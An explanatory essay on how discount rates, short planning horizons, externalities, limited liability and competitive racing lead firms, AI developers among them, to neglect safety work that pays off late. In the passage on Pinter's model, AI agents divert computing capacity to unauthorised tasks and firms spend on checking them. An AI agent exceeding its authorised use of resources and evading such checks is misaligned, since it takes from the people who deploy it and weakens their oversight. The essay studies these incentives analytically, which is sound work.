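# Corporate planning horizons, discounting and investment in safety work that pays off late

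## Why the timing of benefits matters for safety spending

Long-payoff safety work costs money now to prevent harm that would occur years or decades later, and it earns or saves little in the meantime. Examples include a water company filtering out a slow-acting poison and an AI developer studying how to control systems more capable than any it sells today. Critics of business often blame neglect of such work on short-termism, which means giving up larger long-term value for the firm's own shareholders to get smaller early results. The main rival explanation, among several, is that the harm falls on people outside the firm. Governments and philanthropists also have to weigh early results against late ones, though they answer to different people.

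### What a late saving is worth today

Suppose a firm can spend $10 million now to remove a 10% chance of a $1 billion loss. The expected saving, which is the loss multiplied by its probability, comes to $100 million, ten times the outlay. If the loss would arrive next month, the firm would have little to think about. If it would arrive in 50 years, the answer depends on the firm's discount rate, the yearly percentage by which it marks down a later cost or benefit against a present one. What remains after the markdown is the present value:

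present value = future sum / (1 + r)^t

Here r is the discount rate and t is the number of years until the saving arrives. All sums are in today's prices, so inflation does not affect them.

| Discount rate | Present value if the loss would come in 5 years | In 20 years | In 50 years | Break-even delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $91 million | $67 million | $37 million | about 116 years |
| 7% | $71 million | $26 million | $3.4 million | about 34 years |
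| 15% | $50 million | $6 million | $92,000 | about 16 years |

The project costs $10 million and has an expected saving of $100 million. It passes at all three discount rates if the loss it would prevent is 5 years away, but only at 2% if the loss is 50 years away. The discounted saving equals the project's cost when (1 + r)^t = 10, where r is the discount rate and t is the delay in years. At 15%, this break-even delay is about 16.5 years, so a firm using that rate will turn down a tenfold expected return if it has to wait 17 years for it.

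The rates are realistic. In 2023, US government guidance made 2% the default for judging regulations, but the White House budget office rescinded that guidance in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). The office's regulatory branch, OIRA, uses 7% to keep its running account of what regulations cost. In its *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, a $200 million cost one year ahead becomes $187 million. The 15% represents a high hurdle rate, the minimum return a firm requires before it approves a project. Firms often set their hurdle rate above their cost of capital, the return investors require for financing them.

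A firm can care about the future and still discount it. In its guidelines for economic analysis, the US Environmental Protection Agency gives two reasons for discounting: people prefer to consume now rather than later, and capital invested now produces more to consume later (EPA, 2024). The second reason is stronger for a firm, because $10 million invested at 7% grows to about $295 million in 50 years, nearly three times the expected saving from the safety project. The preference for consuming sooner may include pure time preference, which means giving welfare less weight only because it comes later, and not because it is uncertain or because people will be richer by then. Whether anyone may apply pure time preference to other people's lives is an ethical question, and market returns can't settle it.

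Private and social discounting can also differ for reasons such as tax. In an EPA example, an investment returns 5% before tax, the government takes 40% of the return, and the saver keeps 3%. The safety project with a 50-year delay breaks even at about 4.7%, so it passes at the saver's 3% but fails at the 5% that the investment yields to society as a whole. Tax alone creates the gap between these two rates. Economists disagree about which of them should guide the social discount rate, the rate used to judge public policies.

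The 10% probability, by contrast, should be kept out of the discount rate. EPA tells its analysts to treat uncertainty about future benefits separately, because a rate that also includes risk hides how much of the reduction in value comes from time and how much from uncertainty.

### Shrinking and cutting off

A planning horizon is the span of future years whose results a decision-maker takes into account. Unlike a discount rate, which reduces the value of later results gradually, it excludes everything after its final year. A manager who expects to leave in five years and cares about nothing after that may count an expected saving of $100 million in full if it arrives in year 5, but would ignore it if it arrived in year 6. A firm discounting at 15% a year would still value the year-6 saving at $43 million.

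At a 7% discount rate, preventing a loss 50 years away justifies the $10 million outlay once the loss reaches about $3 billion. But a manager who ignores any loss that falls after they leave has no reason to spend the money, however large the loss, and lower interest rates don't change that.

An analysis can sensibly leave out distant years if little would change by including them. EPA lets its analysts stop at a chosen year if the net benefits after it are negligible once discounted, which they can establish only by estimating those benefits at least roughly. Firms may stop simply because they cannot see further ahead. *Presidential Address* (Graham, 2022) reports that finance chiefs consider their corporate plans reliable only two years ahead on average, and say that this span has shrunk. Graham, who has surveyed thousands of finance chiefs over many years, finds that unreliable plans push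 firms towards shorter projects and towards the payback method, under which projects are judged by how soon they return their outlay. A project that returns nothing for 50 years does badly on that test, however large the eventual saving.

Managers also have a personal reason to disregard benefits that will arrive after they leave. *CEO Horizon Problem and Managerial Slack in China* describes how managers' decision horizons are often shorter than shareholders' investment horizons, which leads managers to underinvest in projects with deferred payoffs. Five years is a plausible tenure for a chief executive. Among those who left US companies in the S&P 1500 in 2025, average tenure was 8.5 years and 37% had served five years or less, according to Spencer Stuart's *2025 S&P 1500 CEO Transitions* (2026). Among the larger companies of the S&P 500, the share was 45%. The trend in tenure is less clear.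 O'Kelley and Combe report in *Global CEO Turnover Index* that average tenure at departure in large listed companies worldwide rose to 9.0 years in the first half of 2026, from 6.6 a year before. Tenure is only a rough guide to how far ahead executives look, because someone who will sell shares on leaving has reason to care what buyers expect of the following decade.

### Six explanations for one refusal

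If the firm turns the project down, an observer sees only that it did not spend the money. At least six explanations fit that decision, and they call for different remedies.

| Explanation | Why the firm refuses | What could change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Impatience | It demands a higher return than its investors do | A lower hurdle rate |
| Short tenure | The manager who pays will be gone when the saving arrives | Pay that depends on results after departure |
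| Externality | Other people would bear the loss | A tax or rule that puts the cost on the firm |
| Unobservable benefits | Nobody can point to the accident that did not happen | Rewards for reducing measured risk |
| Limited assets | The firm cannot pay for more harm than it has money | Compulsory insurance, or a minimum of assets |
| Competition | Rivals that skip the work get ahead | A requirement that binds the rivals too |

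Refusing a project with late benefits is short-termism only if the project is worth more than it costs at the rate of return investors require. Suppose a firm's investors require 7% and a safety project costs $10 million. If the loss it would prevent is 50 years away, the project is worth $3.4 million to them, so a manager who refuses it serves them properly, even if the refusal is bad for everyone else. If the loss is 20 years away, the project is worth $26 million to them. A manager who refuses it because a 15% hurdle rate puts its value at $6 million is being short-termist and costs the shareholders about $16 million.

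If the whole $1 billion loss would fall on people who cannot make the firm pay, the firm's own expected saving has a present value of zero at any discount rate and after any delay. Even at a zero discount rate, a firm that considers only its own profit will decline to spend $10 million to save strangers an expected $100 million. The loss is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who decide. If the firm would bear part of the loss, at a zero discount rate it spends the $10 million only when its share exceeds $100 million, a tenth of the total.

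In *What is Stock Market Short-Termism?* (2022), the law professor Mark Roe argues that pollution and climate damage come mostly from firms' ability to push costs onto outsiders, and that a company that leaks toxins into the groundwater for decades is following a long-term strategy. If he is right, taxing share trades or shielding executives from shareholders would do little for the climate, whereas a carbon tax might do a good deal. Roe is defending a thesis about the stock market, and he grants that the evidence on short-termism itself is divided, but the distinction between short-termism and pushing costs onto others doesn't depend on that evidence.

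Delay and externality interact, however. Suppose a court is certain to make the firm pay the full $1 billion, but only when the harm appears in 50 years. At a 7% discount rate, the firm still values the project at $3.4 million and still refuses it. Liability makes the outsiders' loss the firm's own, but discounting over 50 years removes most of that loss's present value. Discounting would not reduce a charge on the risk that is payable today.

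Another weakness of liability is that a firm cannot lose more than its assets, a problem the legal economist Steven Shavell set out in a formal model. Let x be what a firm spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and L the harm. Society does best when the firm chooses x to minimise x + p(x)L. But a risk-neutral firm with assets y smaller than L minimises x + p(x)y instead, and so takes too little care. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets deciding whether to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. In the running example, a firm worth $60 million has an expected loss of at most $6 million, so it will not spend $10 million on prevention even if the loss is due tomorrow.

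Shavell notes that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, where a firm that takes proper care owes nothing, than under strict liability, where care only lowers the chance of having to pay. He adds that insurance can restore the incentive to take care if the insurer can observe the firm's precautions and price them. But a risk-neutral firm with too few assets will not buy insurance voluntarily, since part of the premium would cover losses it could never be made to pay. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish firms that cannot pay from "disappearing" defendants, whom nobody brings to court. Long delays plausibly make both more common, as companies dissolve and evidence is lost.

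A firm may reject a project that would be profitable for the firm itself because it can't observe the benefits. If the chance of a loss is 10%, nine in ten firms that skip the work will have no loss and will be $10 million better off than firms that did it. The title of Repenning and Sterman's *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (2001) comes from a remark by an engineer at a car company. The organisations they studied promoted people who rescued troubled projects, and supervisors there who put off maintenance often had a "grace period" of higher output before the equipment began to fail. Managers drew the wrong lesson from that period because the gain was immediate and the damage was slow and hard to trace.

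Competition can raise the cost of safety work. If the work also delays a product, and the firm loses $100 million in profit to rivals as a result, the total cost is $110 million and the project is not worth funding at any discount rate. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, write that an AI developer that holds back a model for further testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one. They also write that firms have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are "diffuse, delayed, or difficult to trace". Each of these adjectives corresponds to a different row of the table, and lengthening a developer's planning horizon would address only the delay.

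### Safety work that pays early

Plenty of safety work pays off quickly. BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, cut maintenance costs in the 1980s and began to break down often. In 1994 its staff started a programme of planned maintenance and small repairs. Repenning and Sterman report that maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, but that within a few years safety incidents and lost hours had fallen by a factor of four. The refinery estimated that the programme gained it $43 million a year and cost $320,000. Those figures come from people involved in the programme and have no comparison group. The evidence is somewhat better for a similar programme at the chemical company DuPont, where direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at participating plants and rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants.

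An example from the Lima refinery suggests that discounting alone does not explain neglect. A team there spent $5,000 and two weeks stopping the refinery from burning off butane, and saved $1.5 million a year. Team members had known about the problem, and how to fix it, for eight years. No plausible hurdle rate would rule out that return. Repenning and Sterman attribute the delay to staff believing they had no time or resources for improvement.

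Removing arsenic from drinking water has a slower payoff. The treatment costs money from the start, but cancer cases decline only gradually after people's exposure falls. EPA calls this delay the "cessation-lag" and tells analysts to count the benefit when health improves rather than when the water does. The water system's customers are the ones who avoid cancer, and the system itself may never save any money. Safety work that pays off late often has benefits that, as in this case, are both delayed and external to the organization doing the work.

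AI developers also have both kinds of work. Correcting a chatbot that gives unsafe medical advice protects people who use it this year. It also protects sales, since malfunctions can "erode trust and impede adoption", as Bengio and colleagues put it. The benefits of research on how models produce their outputs can come much later, if its main value is in overseeing systems that do not exist yet. Developers cannot easily charge for this research in the meantime, and much of the benefit would go to people who are not their customers. If the harm it could prevent is 50 years away, ordinary discounting may be enough to explain a refusal to fund it. But if the harm is 5 years away, a tenfold expected return justifies the investment even at a 15% discount rate, so something else in the table must explain the refusal.

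## Models of why firms neglect work that pays off late

Economists have turned several of these explanations into formal models. A model can show that one cause is enough to make a sensible manager neglect worthwhile work, but not how often that happens. The models differ on whether it helps to have a patient owner, one who will hold the firm for good and does not care about this year's share price. In some models this owner's firm does the work, and in others it neglects the work just as much as it would under an impatient owner.

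### Borrowing from next year's earnings

Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that managers may inflate earnings even when investors see through the inflation. The economist Michael Jensen had argued in 1986 that managers become short-sighted only when they care too little about the share price. On this view, investors see through inflated earnings, so a manager who wants a high price has no reason to inflate them.

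In Stein's model, a firm's earnings have a lasting part, which drifts from year to year, and a temporary part, which is noise. Nobody observes the two parts separately, so investors use reported earnings to estimate the lasting one. The manager can raise this year's earnings by secretly "borrowing" from next year's, for example by skipping an investment whose cost looks like an ordinary running expense. The manager expects to sell some shares at this year's price. A possible takeover, a coming share issue or a bonus linked to the share price would give the manager much the same reason to care about that price.

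Suppose the skipped item is safety maintenance. A plant can spend $10 million on it this year to avoid $12 million of breakdowns and injury claims next year, and the plant then closes. Investors require a 7% return, so the saving is worth $11.2 million today and the work is worth doing. Investors cannot tell maintenance from other running costs, and for every extra dollar the plant earns this year, they expect it to earn 50 cents more next year. For simplicity, assume the manager owns the whole firm and plans to sell a quarter of it once this year's results are out.

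Suppose investors expect the manager to do the maintenance, but the manager skips it. This year's earnings rise by $10 million. Investors raise their forecast for next year by $5 million, which adds $4.7 million to the firm's value. The manager is selling a quarter of the firm, and so collects about $1.2 million of that increase. The buyers bear part of next year's cost of skipping the maintenance, and the manager, who keeps three quarters of the firm, bears $8.4 million of it in present value. Overall, the manager gains $2.8 million.

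But investors can make this calculation too. If they expect the manager to skip the work, they subtract $10 million from reported earnings before judging the plant, and they allow for a $12 million bill next year. The table shows the manager's gain or loss in each case, compared with doing the maintenance and having investors believe it was done.

| | Investors expect the maintenance | Investors expect the manager to skip it |
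|---|---|---|
| Manager does the maintenance | 0 | −$4.0 million |
| Manager skips it | +$2.8 million | −$1.2 million |

Skipping the work is better for the manager in both columns. A manager who does the work when investors expect it to be skipped reports low earnings, which investors take as a sign of a bad plant. So the manager skips the work, investors expect this, and the manager is $1.2 million worse off without having deceived anyone. Stein compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off.

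In this example a manager who plans to sell less than about 8% of the firm does the maintenance. Stein's general condition for how far the borrowing goes is:

c′(b) = [(1 + r) / (1 − π)] × [1 + πα₀ / r]

Here b is the amount borrowed, and c′(b) is how much of next year's earnings the manager gives up for the last dollar borrowed. The discount rate on the firm's shares is r, π is the fraction of shares the manager sells at the current price, and α₀ is the weight investors put on current earnings when they forecast later ones. When π is zero, c′(b) equals 1 + r, and the manager gives up nothing that earns more than the cost of capital. When π is above zero, c′(b) − 1 is a hurdle rate above the cost of capital. With r at 7% and α₀ at 0.5, selling 1% of the shares raises the hurdle rate to about 16%, and selling 5% raises it to about 53%.

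Those figures only illustrate the formula, since Stein did not estimate its parameters, and the direction of the result is more believable than its size. The figures are large because the full model assumes the firm never closes, so investors project an extra dollar of earnings into every future year and the firm's value rises by about $7.

The 16% also should not be compounded over decades, because in Stein's model the hidden borrowing is repaid after one period. If the same repayment came 20 years later and fell on the shares the manager keeps, the incentive to borrow would still raise the value that the work must deliver only once, by about 8%, or roughly 0.4 percentage points a year. Hidden borrowing therefore explains the neglect of maintenance due this year better than the neglect of research that pays off in 2050, unless the manager expects to sell much more of the firm.

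In Stein's model, managers cut only spending that outsiders can't see. A new factory is easy to identify, and accounts list research costs separately, so Stein expects managers to spare these and cut things like customer service. This makes the model hard to test with accounting data. Share prices rise when firms announce new investment, which Jensen took as evidence that managers weren't underinvesting. Stein replies that a project that has cleared an excessively high hurdle rate must be unusually good, so its announcement should raise the price. The model is also consistent with high valuations for start-ups that lose money for years. Investors can infer little about these firms' future from current earnings, so α₀ is low.

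Stein gives a suggestive example from the chipmaker Analog Devices, which set up a subsidiary in 1980 to finance young technology firms. These firms' losses did not at first appear in Analog's own income statement, but a change in accounting standards in 1985 put them there. The subsidiary's investments fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while Analog's in-house research budget kept growing. This is weak evidence because it covers only one firm, and because the venture losses were reported on a separate line, so investors could have allowed for them.

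A patient owner, for whom π is zero, avoids this problem entirely. But patience addresses only losses that fall on the firm, because Stein's manager considers no others. Shielding managers from the share price may also do harm that the model leaves out. Jensen worried that managers free of such pressure spend shareholders' money on their own projects, and Stein accepts that discretion has drawbacks as well as advantages.

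### Effort goes where the firm can measure it

Neglect can also begin inside the firm, without any role for the stock market. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study an employee with several tasks, some of which the employer cannot measure. Production workers on piece rates, for instance, may produce more goods but take poor care of the machines.

In the simplest version of the model, an employee has two tasks: output, which the employer can measure, and upkeep, which it can't. How tiring the work is depends only on the total effort. Without a bonus, the employee will still do a certain amount of work and doesn't mind how it is divided. If the employer pays any bonus for output, however small, the employee moves all effort to output, because upkeep earns nothing. If the job is worthless without upkeep, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage.

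When the two tasks compete less strictly, some bonus can be worth paying. If the employer can measure output without error, the best bonus per unit is:

bonus = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on output, and B₂ is the same for upkeep. The ratio C₁₂ / C₂₂, derived from the employee's costs, is how much upkeep the employee drops for each extra unit of output effort. If a unit of output effort is worth $10, a unit of upkeep is worth $16, and the ratio is one half, the best bonus is $2. If a unit of upkeep is worth more than $20, the formula gives a negative bonus.

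This model fits late-paying safety work because nobody can measure the benefit by the time the firm settles this year's pay. The model has no discount rate, so a patient owner faces the same difficulty as an impatient one. Besides weakening the bonus, the owner can split the job, giving the easily measured tasks to one employee and the rest to another, or let the person doing the work own the asset. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast-food chains, where franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales while managers of company-owned stores typically get no explicit incentive pay. Franchisees own the future value of the store, so a strong reward for today's sales does not lead them to run it down.

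In the model, an owner seriously neglects upkeep only if they misjudge the bonus or place little value on upkeep. The second case is more troubling. If accidents mostly hurt outsiders, B₂ is small, and a large output bonus serves the owner well. A generous production bonus at a dangerous plant is therefore weak evidence that the owner is impatient.

### Harm larger than the firm

Shavell's model of firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause also does not include time. Its main result is that care varies with assets. Under strict liability, a firm with very few assets takes no care, and above some threshold care rises with assets. Under a negligence rule, a firm starts taking full care at a lower level of assets than under strict liability, and that level is less than the harm it could do.

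Suppose, in a variant of the earlier $1 billion example, that $10 million of care cuts the chance of the loss from 10% to 2%, saving society an expected $80 million. Under strict liability, care lowers the firm's expected payment by 8% of its assets, so the firm takes care only if it has more than $125 million. Under negligence, care removes the whole expected payment, which is 10% of the firm's assets, so the firm takes care if it has more than $100 million.

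These calculations treat care as effort, as Shavell does, but the result can change when care costs money. *Judgment Proofness and the Choice between Monetary and Nonmonetary Care* (Friehe and Tabbach, 2014) shows that a firm with too few assets to cover its liability may spend more on care than is efficient. A plausible reason is that victims cannot claim money the firm has already spent on precautions.

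A patient owner of such a firm underspends as much as an impatient one. Long delay still makes the problem worse, for a reason unrelated to discounting. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, argue that when disease appears long after exposure, firms have many ways to avoid paying. The paper concentrates on one of these, moving the hazardous stage of production to a separate company. In a book chapter with the same title, Ringleb and Wiggins link changes in liability rules to substantial changes in how fast small corporations entered risky sectors. Setting up such a company years before anyone falls ill takes foresight, so a longer planning horizon could make this kind of neglect more common.

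The extreme case is a disaster that leaves nobody to sue. One anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, writes that AI developers rush and underinvest in safety because they stand to gain trillions of dollars from AI that could automate the economy, but would not face liability if it caused human extinction. This argument is the expert's own and not a finding of the study, but it closely follows Shavell's logic.

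### Racing developers

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), rival AI developers make their safety decisions only once, and the incentive to finish first can lead them to sacrifice safety.

In an invented example, two developers compete for a $10 billion prize. If both test carefully, each has an even chance of winning, worth $5 billion. If only one skips the tests, it is certain to win but runs a 20% risk of a disaster that destroys the prize, so it expects $8 billion and its rival gets nothing. If both skip the tests, each expects $4 billion. Each developer therefore expects more from skipping, whatever its rival does, but when both skip, each expects $1 billion less than if both had tested. Because each developer decides only once, the discount rate doesn't affect the choice.

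*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually choose how fast to develop, from zero to full speed. A safety line, representing the state of safety research and institutions, moves forward at a fixed fraction g of full speed. While the more advanced firm is beyond the line, both firms face a hazard rate, the probability per period of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet. A catastrophe permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at the smaller rate β.

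Fudenberg and Koh compare "racing", in which both firms always go at full speed, with "pacing", in which firms that are level on the safety line advance together along it. The outcome depends on the effective hazard h, the constant hazard rate that would give a race starting from the line its actual value. The example uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, taken from one of their illustrations.

| Effective hazard h | In the example | Stable outcomes for firms level on the safety line |
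|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing, and never lasting joint pacing |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing, and not the strategy of always racing |

In the middle row the firms can get stuck. With h at 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, pacing together is worth 0.40 per unit of initial profit to each firm, and racing together is worth 0.345. Yet a firm slightly ahead that slows down alone, against a rival that always races, gets only 0.340. (The rates here are per unit of the model's own time, so a discount rate of 3 does not mean 300% a year.)

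The discount rate, r, matters in two ways. The first concerns arrangements more elaborate than simple pacing, including ones that rely on threats or on taking turns. When h is in the lowest band and

r + h > (α² + β²) / (α − β)

every self-enforcing arrangement between firms that start level on the safety line has both racing forever. Each firm can secure the racing payoff for itself whatever its rival does, so any arrangement must offer the pair at least twice that amount. Heavy discounting limits what they could gain from a lead built up later, and then nothing except joint racing yields enough. In the example the right-hand side is 5, so r has to exceed at least 4.5. Greater patience would break the condition without rescuing permanent pacing, which fails throughout that band.

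The discount rate can also shift the cutoffs, depending on how the technology's danger grows. If danger keeps growing as the firms move further beyond the safety line, a lower discount rate makes pacing easier to sustain, because the worst of the danger comes late in the race. If the danger jumps to its full level at once, the discount rate does not affect the cutoffs.

The firms in this model never choose a safety budget, because the line moves at the same speed whatever they spend. Their only precaution is to hold back. They also count a catastrophe only as lost profit, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms which cared about the wider losses would find pacing easier. Secrecy makes pacing harder, because the longer a firm can hide its progress, the bigger the lead it can build before a rival reacts.

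Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that making a shared catastrophe worse does not deter anyone from racing to lead. In simplified form, the leader gets a prize V, the follower gets S, and both bear an expected catastrophe cost of pD, where p is the probability and D the damage. The gain from leading is (V − pD) − (S − pD), which equals V − S because the catastrophe cost cancels. Tan stresses that this holds at any discount rate. Tan also cites Growiec and Prettner (2025), in which a higher existential risk makes people more impatient and so less willing to pay to reduce it.

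The two models disagree because they make different assumptions about what a firm achieves by waiting. Tan assumes the rival will accelerate whatever the firm does, so a firm that waits loses the prize without reducing the risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leading firm can reduce the danger by pausing, and its rival may stop once it has caught up. The position of a developer with a clear lead seems closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model, while that of several evenly matched developers, each sure that the others will continue, seems closer to Tan's.

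### When customers pay for the accidents

Markets also give developers a reason to spend on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing businesses. A travel agency, for example, might use the provider's model in a chatbot that gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. This hurts the agency's reputation but, by assumption, not the provider's.

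The provider first chooses how much to invest in safety training. Each business then bargains with the provider over a fee, chooses how much safety training to do itself, and competes for customers. A safer model causes fewer costly accidents, so businesses will pay more for it. The provider therefore earns something from safety even though it bears no liability.

The provider does not earn the full value of its investment, because bargaining splits the gain. With subscription fees, and where businesses also do some training themselves, the provider invests φ^(1/(1 − ρ)) times the level that is best for the industry, where φ is the provider's bargaining power and ρ measures how well its safety data carry over to its customers' uses. If both are one half, the provider invests a quarter of that level. The businesses, by contrast, tend to invest more than would maximise the industry's total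 profit, because each wants an edge over the others.

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers smaller errors that become rarer with more training data. Harm to third parties counts only if it costs a business money through fines or lost reputation. Delayed harm is left out, since accident costs arrive at the same time as the sales that cause them. The main measure of welfare does not directly include harm to consumers from accidents. Within these limits, the argument is persuasive. It suggests that developers will pay to fix faults their customers notice, but gives no reason to think they will pay for research on dangers no customer has yet encountered.

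Firms may also neglect safety work when they share a risk. In Pinter (2026), *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, firms give computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it to unauthorised tasks and so raise the chance of a loss that hits the whole economy. Each investor allows for its own exposure to the loss but takes the probability as given. Pinter finds that welfare can rise if all firms together shift a little money from capacity to checking on their agents. Spending more on checks without cutting capacity does not necessarily help, because wages rise and make honest work by the agents less profitable.

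The diffuse, delayed and hard-to-trace harms that Bengio and colleagues warn about would each interrupt Tsoy's mechanism at a different point. If harm is diffuse, no single customer loses enough to bargain over it. If it is delayed, it comes after the parties have agreed on the fee. If nobody can trace it, customers cannot tell which provider's model is safer. Bengio and colleagues give the example of AI-made intimate images of people who never consented, where the product's price leaves out the costs to victims. Courts might shift such costs back, but Bengio and colleagues say it is uncertain whether existing liability law can do so, partly because developers, application builders, deployers and users share responsibility.

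### What each mechanism predicts

| Mechanism | Where neglect should be worst | What a patient owner would change |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden borrowing (Stein) | Costs that outsiders cannot tell from running expenses, in mature firms whose managers need a high share price soon | The firm would do all the work that pays for its shareholders |
| Measured tasks (Holmstrom and Milgrom) | Jobs that combine a bonus for output with unmeasured upkeep | The owner would weaken the bonus or split the job, if accidents cost the firm enough |
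| Limited assets (Shavell) | Firms that could cause far more harm than they could pay for | Nothing |
| Racing (Fudenberg and Koh) | Rivals that hide their progress and see little danger to their own profits | Pacing would become easier, if danger grows as the race goes on |
| Customers' accident costs (Tsoy) | Harm that no paying customer bears | Nothing |

When a firm in financial trouble spends less on safety, it is hard to tell which model in this table explains the cut, because both Stein's and Shavell's predict it. The firm may need to issue shares soon, which strengthens the temptation in Stein's model, and it has little left to lose, which weakens its reason to take care in Shavell's. The models differ on which spending the firm will cut. If the cause is hidden borrowing, as in Stein's model, the firm should keep spending on items that investors can see and cut work that would have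 saved it money within a few years. Limited assets, the cause in Shavell's model, should have little effect on spending to prevent small accidents, which even a weak firm can pay for, but a large effect on spending to prevent disasters.

Comparing listed firms with similar private ones gives a cleaner test. Hidden borrowing against future earnings should largely disappear in private firms whose owners never intend to sell. If private firms neglect harm to outsiders as much as listed firms do, the stock market is not the cause.

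## What executives say and the returns they demand

Many executives admit they would give up some long-term value to report the earnings investors expect. For *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (2005), Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed finance chiefs and other senior finance staff at 401 firms, mostly in November 2003, and interviewed 20 executives at length. About one in ten of those they approached for the survey replied. Most of the results below come from the 312 firms that said they were publicly listed.

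### Meeting this quarter's target

One question asked executives what their company might do, within the accounting rules, if it looked likely to miss its earnings target near the end of a quarter. Of the listed firms, 80% agreed that they might cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance. About 55% might delay a new project, even at a small loss of value. Only 8% might change an accounting assumption, such as one used to calculate pension costs. One finance chief explained that auditors can second-guess a firm's accounting but can't easily challenge an ordinary business decision. Because the question grouped maintenance with research and advertising, we can't tell from the 80% how many firms would put off repairs that keep people safe, though some of the interviewed executives mentioned deferring maintenance.

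Another question was about a project returning 16% at a company whose cost of capital was 12%. The project was as risky as the rest of the company and would lower that quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share. Stock analysts expected earnings of $1.90 a share.

| Earnings per share without the project | With the project | Average chance that the firm goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% |
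| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% |

The project is the same in every row, so the fall from 80% to 59% comes from missing the analysts' forecast. In the last row, the firm is heading for $1.40, which is 50 cents below the forecast, so saving 10 cents by skipping the project wouldn't be enough to meet it. Graham and colleagues had expected more firms to go ahead in that case, but this firm is the least likely to invest. Perhaps managers dislike reporting lower earnings even when no target is at stake.

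In interviews, finance chiefs said a miss of a few cents matters so much because the market expects any well-run firm to be able to find the money to meet its target, so investors take a miss as a sign of hidden trouble. One compared it to seeing a cockroach and assuming there are hundreds behind the walls. This is close to the trap in Stein's model, where a manager who doesn't inflate earnings looks worse than they are.

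The survey also included 46 private firms, which were at least as willing as listed firms to cut, with 86% saying they might reduce discretionary spending and 59% that they might delay a project. But this is weak evidence against Stein's model, because the sample is small and nobody asked whether the owners planned to sell. Private firms also have lenders to satisfy. About 70% of them said that meeting earnings benchmarks helps them avoid breaching loan terms, compared with 27% of listed firms.

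When executives were asked how much value their firm would give up to avoid bumpy earnings, 52% said a small amount, 24% a moderate amount and 2% a large amount. Delaying a project by one quarter does little harm if its benefits are 20 years away, but the harm grows if the next quarter is also tight and the project is delayed again.

Answers to hypothetical questions may also not show what executives actually do. Graham and colleagues suspect that their figures are a lower bound, because people are reluctant to admit to destroying value, but they also warn that beliefs may not match actions. *A CEO Survey of U.S. Companies’ Time Horizons and Hurdle Rates* (Poterba and Summers, 1995) reports 228 usable replies to a 1990 survey of the chief executives of the Fortune 1,000, a list of large US companies. By contrast, when these executives were asked about their actual decisions, 81% said their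 firm had never passed up a profitable investment because the stock market might penalise it. Yet the same executives said they would invest 21% more in long-term projects, on average, if the market valued those projects properly. The two answers are hard to reconcile, and Poterba and Summers advise caution about both.

In a survey by McKinsey (2014) and the Canada Pension Plan Investment Board, a large investor, 79% of executives and directors said they felt most pressure to deliver financial results within two years or less. 73% thought their company should plan at least three years ahead, but only just over half said its management did.

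### How far hurdle rates exceed the cost of capital

A firm applies its hurdle rate to every project it considers, in good quarters and bad. Poterba and Summers found an average hurdle rate of 12.2% a year after inflation, higher than the annual returns, also after inflation, that investors had earned since the 1920s on US shares (about 7%) or corporate bonds (less than 2%). Firms with riskier shares did not report higher hurdle rates, although textbook finance predicts they would. Meier and Tarhan surveyed 127 companies for *Corporate Investment Decision Practices And the Hurdle Rate Premium Puzzle* and also found hurdle rates above the cost of capital.

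Two other answers to Poterba and Summers suggest that firms are not uniformly impatient. Executives said that, on average, 21% of their research budgets went to projects they didn't expect to pay off within five years, slightly more than they recalled for ten years earlier. Most firms also used several hurdle rates, and the highest and lowest differed by an average of 11 percentage points. The few executives who explained the difference said that strategic projects, such as entering a new market, got the low rates. A safety project's chances of funding may therefore depend more on whether the firm classes it as strategic than on the firm's average hurdle rate.

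The most detailed evidence comes from what managers tell investors. *Corporate Discount Rates* (Gormsen and Huber, 2025) uses transcripts of conference calls on which managers of listed firms discuss results and plans with analysts, usually every quarter. Managers have some reason to be accurate on these calls, since analysts can compare a stated rate with later results and lawyers can cite it in court. Research assistants read 74,000 paragraphs from 2002 to 2021 and recorded both the firm's hurdle rate and its own estimate of its cost of capital, called the perceived cost of capital. The data cover about 2,500 firms in 20 countries, and the same firm often appears more than once.

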